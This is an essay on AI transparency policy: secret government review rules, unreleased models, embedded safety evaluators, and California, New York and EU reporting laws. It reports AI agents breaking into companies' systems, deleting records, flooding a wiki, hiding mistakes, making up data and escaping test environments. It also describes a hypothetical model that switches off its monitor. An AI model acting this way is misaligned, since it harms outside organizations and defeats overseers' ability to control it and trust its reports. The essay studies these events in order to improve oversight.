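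Other governments publish their thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and a California law, SB 53, uses 10²⁶ to define a frontier model. These thresholds are crude because they measure computing power rather than what a model can do, but a developer can tell in advance whether the law applies. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute generally supported Trump's order but told PBS he was concerned about how vaguely it defined the models that qualify. The White House could keep the exact score secret and describe the threshold in words, for example by announcing that it wants to review any model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software with little human help.

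The case for secrecy is weakest for the rules, which should specify how agencies protect a company's model, what each side must keep confidential and how the parties choose trusted partners. Knowing these terms would not help anyone pass the benchmark or attack a computer. In 2017, the White House published a comparable document, its charter for deciding which software flaws to keep secret, and it did not have to reveal the flaws.

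The framework's secrecy matters even though it is voluntary and the companies it applies to have read it, because it also affects people who never agreed to it. If a powerful model can find security flaws, the organizations that get it early can repair their systems first. A hospital or software company that is not a trusted partner may have to wait, without knowing why or how to apply. Similarly, most complaints during the Spectre embargo came from or concerned those who had been left out.

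### Incumbents and favorites

Large AI companies also know rules that some of their rivals do not. A company that has read the framework can plan a launch around the government's review and build the required security in advance, while one that has not may lose weeks in a market where developers release new frontier models every few months or faster. Companies present at the discussions can also shape the rules. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller labs and open-source labs, which release their models for anyone to download and modify, feared the framework would entrench closed models that customers regard as "government-approved". Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely absent from the August preview.

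The size of this advantage is uncertain. Forlini reported that some smaller companies attended the August meeting, and the White House said it was talking to many more companies than the three that had seen the draft. The framework reportedly covers only closed models that are among the most capable and pose national security risks. If so, it doesn't apply to anything most small labs build, and open-source developers are exempt. Both groups might still lose customers who want a model the government has checked. Publishing the seven-page document would let them find out whether they have reason to worry.

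Secrecy also makes it impossible to rule out favoritism. Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the administration has used regulation to pressure companies and has retaliated against AI developers that restricted how it could use their technology. In August a federal court in California found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech by designating the company a supply-chain risk. However, an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under another law in September (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

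No evidence has emerged that officials chose trusted partners as a political favor. If the names came from companies' customer lists, the companies probably proposed most of them, which would leave officials less room to pick friends. But officials could still have removed names, and outsiders cannot compare the partners with those who were refused. For the same reason, honest officials cannot prove that they treated everyone alike. They could publish the selection criteria and the number of partners in each industry without naming anyone.

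### Costs so far

The secrecy has led to a lawsuit, a protest from groups that rarely agree, and critical letters from members of both parties in Congress. The letters from Budd and Khanna are about CAISI's silence, not the framework itself. These effects are modest. Officials have had to search for records and defend their refusal, but no court is known to have ordered them to release the framework or stop using it.

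The coalition predicted more serious costs, warning that a confidential framework would erode public trust and help the largest companies capture their regulator. No published poll appears to have measured the framework's effect on trust, and there is no public evidence that the secrecy has made AI companies less willing to cooperate. Companies that have read the rules may like the arrangement, and since the list of participants is secret, an outsider might not notice if one withdrew.

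The White House could lose more if Congress objects. Companies share information through GOLD EAGLE under certain legal protections. When Protect Democracy sued, these were due to expire on September 30, though the Senate had voted to extend them into December. A senior official had admitted that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Members of Congress therefore had to consider extending protections for a program whose terms, according to Protect Democracy, they had not seen. Lawmakers are also drafting their own rules for testing frontier models, but they cannot learn from the framework while the White House withholds it.

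## Unreleased AI models and unreported safety problems

The White House framework concerns AI models that companies intend to release, but companies also use models that outsiders cannot try. In internal deployment, a company uses a model itself before or instead of releasing it. The model may write the company's software, produce training data or help develop the next model. Outsiders may not know what it can do or how it has misbehaved.

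In August 2026, Anthropic described an unreleased model, "Model 2", in a risk report. Its staff used the model heavily for coding and other work, and it showed a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, but the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The report made Model 2 a shallow secret, meaning that outsiders knew it existed but lacked full details about it.

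Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters at a briefing that companies often run their models internally without the safeguards they add for the public, so published safety tests may not represent how the models are used (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Companies sometimes have a good reason to leave these safeguards off. For example, to measure how well a model can hack, testers have to switch off the filters that would stop it from trying.

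### The case against secret development

In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had left OpenAI the year before, argued against developing AI in secret. He expected that the first company to build AI that could match human experts at almost everything would keep it secret for some months. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether it was safe. They would be inclined to decide that it was, because otherwise they would have to admit they had been taking huge risks. Thousands of outside researchers who might have spotted a mistake would not know there was anything to check.

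Kokotajlo also objected that secrecy could give a company's leaders and a few officials the power to decide how to use the most capable AI in the world without Congress, the courts or the public knowing that there was a decision to make. Meanwhile, foreign rivals would probably find out through spying, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb while most of Congress knew nothing about it. He wanted companies to publish their internal measurements and safety arguments, let employees talk about how they use unreleased models, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access.

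In *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (2025), deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and policy researcher Charlotte Stix similarly called companies' private, internal development of AI a serious threat to society.

In 2025, OpenAI's tests failed to catch that an update had made GPT-4o flatter its users and agree with them too readily. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* suggests that outside experts might have spotted the problem. Ordinary users did notice it, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A model used only within the company that made it has far fewer users who might complain, and all of them are employees.

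### The case for keeping quiet

Bostrom had examined the opposite worry in a 2017 paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. OpenAI had launched in December 2015 with a promise to share its research widely, and many people assumed that this was the safe course. Bostrom thought openness would mostly do good in the short term, but he was less sure about the period when someone was close to building very advanced AI. A developer that is six months ahead can spend four months on safety work and still finish first. If shared research cuts its lead to one month, it has to skip most of that work or lose the race. (The figures are only an illustration.)

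He therefore judged each kind of openness separately. Sharing safety techniques and being open about goals seemed likely to help, but sharing source code, scientific results and possibly information about capabilities could tighten the race. In line with this concern, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training methods when it released the model in 2023, citing both competition and safety.

Bostrom's distinction is hard to apply to a report about a misbehaving model. If a company reveals that its model broke into another company's servers, it shares a safety problem but also tells competitors what its model can do. Kokotajlo thinks this does little harm because rivals are already racing as hard as they can. He may be right about governments, which have spies. American companies probably know less about each other's unreleased work, so they could learn more from an announcement. Much of the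 disagreement depends on how much such announcements speed up competitors, which nobody has measured.

Disclosure could also help criminals. A company that announces a powerful model gives thieves a reason to steal it, and a detailed account of a break-in may teach someone to repeat it. These risks are a good reason to withhold technical details until the affected companies have repaired their systems, as software companies do with security flaws, but a weak reason to hide the break-in itself, especially from its victims.

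The last argument for secrecy is that engineers who expect every internal report to end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit may write fewer or vaguer reports. In 2026, Anthropic referred to a related practice, a "blameless postmortem culture", in which investigators look for faults in the system instead of people to punish. But a company can publish what its models did while keeping its employees' names and first drafts private.

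### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face learned that AI agents had broken into its systems. It announced this on July 16 without knowing whose agents they were. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and on July 21 the company told Hugging Face and the public that the agents were its own. The model mainly responsible was one OpenAI had built for internal research and never meant to release.

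OpenAI therefore acted promptly once it understood what had happened, but it had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. This gives Kokotajlo's argument some support, because information that stays with a few people may not reach anyone who sees what it means. But OpenAI failed to pass information along inside the company, and greater openness to the public might not have fixed that.

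Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had entered real organizations' systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic began the review and stopped its hacking tests on July 23, notified the organizations on July 27 and published its report on July 30. The two victims it had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

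Anthropic might have kept running the faulty tests if OpenAI had not made its disclosure. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew that the test machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic had generally reviewed only samples of its test records and had never looked for such incidents, so it could not disclose them.

### What the first report got wrong

On September 9 Anthropic published a longer analysis that corrected the first one. The company's July search had missed some records, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then checked about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

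Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is how well models follow their developers' intentions. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic took this as evidence that they believed it. By September, it thought the models had been biased toward that conclusion and had acted recklessly, and it said it should not have inferred their beliefs from what they wrote. It blamed the weak first analysis partly on wanting to disclose quickly.

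Two other changes made the incidents look worse. In July the company was encouraged that its newest model had stopped after identifying its target as real. When researchers reran that model from earlier points in the same exercise, it usually continued, so its stopping may have been luck. According to the September analysis, one model had also deleted some of a company's records, which the July report had not mentioned.

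Even with these corrections, Anthropic should not have waited until September, because the victims needed to secure their systems in July. A company can report the facts within days and explain them later. Anthropic's mistake was to publish, along with the facts, a reassuring interpretation that it had an obvious interest in believing.

At least one other party could also tell the public. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models had taken 19 unauthorized actions on the internet during its own tests. All but a few involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

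### OpenAI's wiki and its six reports

On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective revealed that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on an almost abandoned German software wiki. The next day, OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the episode and promised to publish rules for reporting such behavior (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026).

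The posts seem to have done little damage, and critics focused on OpenAI's silence. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and that existing American transparency laws would not have covered these events. European rules have a similar gap. They set deadlines for reporting serious security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that strange posts on a wiki don't clearly count as either.

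On September 16, OpenAI published its rules in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on behavior it had seen in the previous six months. The behavior included models hiding their mistakes and making up data, according to Constantin's *Not solved* (2026). *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) notes that the company was also introducing a process for employees to report safety problems internally. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that agents had escaped from another test environment, and it paused training for the second time in three months.

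### Agreements that silenced former employees

People outside an AI company depend heavily on its employees to learn about models it has not released. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company. Those who signed could not mention that the agreement existed, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo had refused, expecting to give up most of his family's wealth.

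The agreements were a secret rule about what former employees could say, and they were a deep secret because the public did not know they existed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that contained such terms and bore his signature. Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not take their shares and released most of them from the ban on criticism. In June, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly demanded the right to warn people about AI risks.

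OpenAI could have avoided this with almost no loss of security, because its employees' ordinary confidentiality agreements already protected its technical secrets. The ban on criticism mainly protected its reputation. OpenAI now has a published policy that forbids retaliation against employees who raise safety concerns and confirms that they may go to government agencies. Anthropic had used similar clauses with some departing employees, but said in July 2024 that it would not enforce them against people with safety concerns.

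### The leak of November 2026

On November 24, 2026, more than two dozen sources described debates about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to control them in internal tests. Many employees no longer thought these models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

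The public already knew that stronger models existed, because Anthropic had described Model 2 in August and one of its mathematicians had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The leak revealed how worried the staff were, but readers could not tell how many employees agreed with the anonymous sources or examine the test results behind their fears. The companies could have published more of those results, although that would also have given competitors more information about the models.

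OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed training a model to improve security. Six days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the delay was six weeks or more and that no incident had prompted it.

### Whether early disclosure reduced the damage

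The cases differ in how quickly the public learned of them and from whom:

| Case | When it happened | When the public learned | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | From July 11, 2026, after warning signs in late May | July 21 for OpenAI's role, 10 days after the break-in began | Hugging Face, on July 16 |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April 2026 | July 30, at least three months after the earliest | Anthropic |
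| Anthropic's fourth incident | January 2026 | September 9, more than seven months later | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's six reports | The six months before publication | September 16, up to six months later | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's exit agreements | By April 2023 | May 2024, at least a year later | Former employees and Vox |
| Fears about unreleased models | No single date | November 24, 2026 | Employees, through Axios |

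Most of the voluntary disclosures were made under some outside pressure. OpenAI disclosed the break-in after Hugging Face had already announced it, and OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's review. OpenAI released its six reports less than two weeks after outsiders had exposed the wiki posts.

OpenAI faced a stronger official reaction to the July break-ins than Anthropic did. Fifteen states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence, and California's attorney general reportedly began an investigation. The difference may be due entirely to severity. The Hugging Face break-in was much worse than Anthropic's incidents. Many agents worked together for days, and they were later found to have breached a second company. Anthropic may also have benefited from finding its own incidents and speaking before its victims did, but the different reactions don't establish that.

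Anthropic also drew criticism despite its report. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) presented the report as the second such admission by a major AI company that month. Fortune (2026) reported that when the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Reporting incidents sooner would not have answered his objection, which was to what the companies were building.

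OpenAI's wiki posts and its six reports make a fairer comparison, since both concerned misbehavior that did little obvious harm. Outsiders revealed the wiki posts, and OpenAI had to admit that it had kept quiet about them. It released the six reports itself and could present them as the start of a regular practice. This fits the experiments on AI use, in which people were trusted less if someone else exposed their use of AI than if they admitted it themselves. However, the two disclosures came within two weeks of each other, so the reactions to them are hard to separate.

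The practical benefits of disclosure are easier to see. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to find and fix its faulty tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), after its own report the company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, and then asked its testing partners to adopt new precautions. These pauses slowed the company's work, but it would have needed them even if nobody outside had known about the incidents.

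### Whether keeping a model internal makes it safe

Some people inside and outside AI companies want the strongest models never to be released. This would prevent some harm, because criminals cannot use a model they have no access to. Delaying a release also gives other companies time to fix their software. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities.

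But the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was internal, as was one of the models in Anthropic's incidents. Internal models may run with fewer safeguards, close to the company's own code and computers, and they can still be stolen. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in releasing models, but its own incidents support the statement.

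A company can also withhold a model without hiding it, as Anthropic did with Model 2. It can publish what the model can do, how it has misbehaved and which safeguards employees use. If Anthropic and OpenAI stop releasing their strongest models, users will no longer find the faults that company tests miss, and outsiders will depend on what the companies publish, on leaks and on any inspectors given access voluntarily or by law.

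## Confidential inspection and reporting of AI safety

An AI company can let a few outsiders examine material it will not publish and tell the public what they conclude. Auditors of listed companies already work this way, examining books that investors know mainly through the auditors' opinion. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing safety evaluators into their offices on similar terms. Under laws in California and Europe, some confidential safety reports already went to officials. These are all forms of delegated oversight, which can fail. It failed with the NSA's phone records program, whose exposure discredited the court and committees that had approved it.

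### Why publication cannot verify a safety claim

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publication alone cannot give people good reason to trust a frontier developer. When developers publish test results, they rarely state the exact test conditions or whether they softened or withheld worse results. Some of the missing details should stay confidential, and many take an expert to interpret. The paper therefore proposes frontier AI auditing, in which independent experts use deep, secure access to non-public information to check a developer's safety claims and compare its practices with outside standards.

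The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1 matches the best practice of early 2026, when auditors relied heavily on what the company told them and could draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, they have more access, rely less on the company's word, and examine the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally. The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

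Suppose a company says that it monitors everything its internal models do. An AAL-1 auditor might test the monitor on records the company supplied. At AAL-2 she might also interview the staff who run it and look for models it doesn't cover. Only at AAL-4 could she be sure that nobody had hidden a model from her. (The example is only an illustration.)

The full report would go to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Many of the paper's coauthors work for organizations that do these assessments, so they stand to gain from more auditing, but their point about what published results leave out is still correct.

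In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that there is much to audit yet. Accountants check precise claims against settled standards, but AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too vague to prove or disprove, and nobody has a settled way to measure the risk. Cotra, who worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in by the evaluation group METR, wants evaluators to gather evidence and publish as much of it as they can, because readers who saw only verdicts could not tell whether an evaluator had been careful or lenient.

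### The dispute over publication rights

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But in October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work.

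Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted strict control until at least October 5, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), but by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, though it kept a right to approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

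Trade secrets and safety evidence often overlap, as they do in reports of misbehaving models. For example, a rival could learn about a company's strategy from the amount of computing power behind its new model, and an evaluator could use the same information to judge how quickly the model's abilities may grow. An honest company and an honest evaluator could reasonably disagree about whether to publish that figure.

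### What the companies agreed to

On October 15 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Three of the arrangements compare as follows:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
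| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member |
| Access | Six people with access like an employee's | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests |
| What the company can remove | Non-public information, but it cannot veto a report | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | Non-public information, and all results about internal-only models |
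| Whether the evaluator can reveal that it did so | Yes, including whether findings depended on it | Yes, including how it affects the conclusions | Yes, if it meaningfully affected the conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

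OpenAI's other two assessors are METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest training run of one kind. Goodfire studies how models work internally. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought this arrangement looked much like contract work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar rules for who sees which findings, but under the pilot's terms the public will get nothing about internal models.

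### METR's redacted report

On November 5, METR published its first major report based on close access to Anthropic. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

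METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore could not check most of the reasoning behind those conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a serious safety reason if racing makes AI more dangerous, as Bostrom argued, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose a particular redaction served.

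In October Anthropic had said that it could require only narrow redactions, and redacting most of the key evidence is not narrow. However, METR had begun the work in August, so older terms may have applied. Not every company review ends this way. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

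METR was allowed to mention the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing evidence was therefore a shallow secret, one readers knew existed. They could tell how much they were taking on trust and give more weight to what METR had published, such as an estimate from benchmark scores that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before. Some redactions, though, were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

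METR also used its access to compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. Anthropic also judged the estimate more likely to be too high than too low, so the public statement was not false. But METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative, and people who read only the public report could not have noticed the difference.

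### Narrow access at OpenAI

Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce said its access was not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. This rule would discourage anyone who wanted to report a problem quietly. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet existed for this kind of work, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

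In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterization (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right, but they know about the dispute because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work. Without that right, OpenAI could have narrowed the assessment and still advertised that Apollo had carried one out.

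### California's SB 53

All these arrangements are voluntary. In July 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* proposed a law that would require the largest developers to publish their safety rules, with redactions for sensitive information, and forbid them to lie about following those rules. California passed SB 53, which takes a similar approach, in September 2025, and the law took effect in January 2026.

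The law's main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, including risks from models it uses internally. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require it to hire any.

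A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These rules are meant to make each redaction visible, as in METR's report, but the developer decides what counts as a trade secret.

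Developers report other information only to the state. They must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal models, by default every three months. They must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. One such incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The public cannot obtain the reports through a records request, but from 2027 the office will publish an anonymized yearly summary.

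SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. They may report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. The law does not protect someone who goes to a journalist. Because it covers employees, it probably does not protect an outside evaluator from METR or Apollo who works in the same office.

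### New York, the European Union and Congress

New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025 and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Its publication requirements largely follow those of SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with SB 53's 15 days. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It has no whistleblower section, so employees must rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

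The European Union gives its regulator much more. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused. A company that follows it gives the EU's AI Office its safety framework and, by the time it releases a model, a detailed report on that model's risks, both essentially unredacted. It must usually also have the model tested by independent evaluators, whom it chooses. It publishes summaries only if they are needed to assess or reduce the risks. It must first report a serious incident within two to 15 days, with the shortest deadline for a major disruption of critical infrastructure. European law also protects whistleblowers who go public in some circumstances, for example if the authorities fail to act.

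By December 4, 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major AI proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so companies could no longer choose their inspectors.

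### One finding under each set of rules

Suppose that on March 1, 2027, an evaluator and the company she is inspecting discover that an unreleased model has been switching off a monitor during ordinary work. They trace the behavior to a new training method, which the company considers its main advantage over rivals. The model has harmed nobody, and the company plans to release it in September.

Under Anthropic's terms, METR would know at once that the model had evaded its monitor. It could publish that conclusion within weeks, since its November report came out a week after its staff finished. But Anthropic could remove the description of the method. The public would learn of the evasion and that METR could not disclose why it happened. A rival about to adopt the same method would learn nothing that could help it avoid the problem.

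If the evaluator worked for Transluce at OpenAI, she could not publish the result while the model remained internal. The board's safety committee would see the complete findings, but the public would have to wait until at least September. Apollo could include the conclusion in its planned report on internal use, subject to redaction. If it had learned about the training method only from a conversation with an engineer, however, it would need OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence.

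If the company decided that the behavior showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, New York officials would hear about it by about March 4 and California officials by March 16. The Californian public might then find an anonymous mention of it in the yearly summary in 2028. If the company decided otherwise, California would receive at most a mention of the behavior in the next summary of internal risks. An employee on the safety team who disagreed could go to the attorney general the same day.

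In Europe, the finding would probably not count as a serious incident, because it had caused no harm. The AI Office would receive the explanation with the model report in September, after the company had used the model internally for six months. The congressional proposals would not help in time. A government evaluator under the SAFE AI Act could have learned of the problem in March, but most of that draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

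Officials could therefore learn of the danger within days while the public waited for months. That delay may be reasonable if the officials can act, but SB 53 only lets California fine a company for breaking its rules and gives the state no general power to stop the company from using a dangerous model internally. The trade secret causes a different problem, because the evaluator must hide the warning from the companies best able to use it. Cotra notes that people who have tried to share such evidence privately between companies found it very difficult.

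### Capture, dependence and scarce experts

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw if they applied to it. He adds that METR is too small and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers and the bank cannot send them away.

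METR's conduct is some evidence against the charge of capture. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A captured evaluator would have had little reason to publish that, or to mention how much evidence Anthropic had removed. But the disagreement was about a warning threshold, and METR has not yet publicly told Anthropic to stop using a model.

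The objection that evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate is harder to answer. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, and Transluce accepts none from OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and workspace. But *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while conceding that pooled or government funding would be better. Even an unpaid evaluator needs the company's permission to return, and a company can exclude an evaluator it does not want. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

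Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts so that companies cannot shop for lenient auditors, waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry, and a body to audit the auditors, modeled on the one that oversees American accounting firms. These would help, but they require many more auditors than exist. METR is inspecting both Anthropic and OpenAI. To prevent leaks, the companies and evaluators have discussed banning people from working at two companies at once, but this would worsen the shortage and stop the same people from comparing the two.

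Government inspectors would not depend on a company's permission, since the company could not dismiss them. They might still lack expertise, and they could keep their findings secret, as the White House has done with its framework for testing frontier models. A law that put inspectors inside AI companies would therefore need to guarantee them the right that METR and Apollo negotiated for themselves, to tell the public when someone has removed evidence or refused access.
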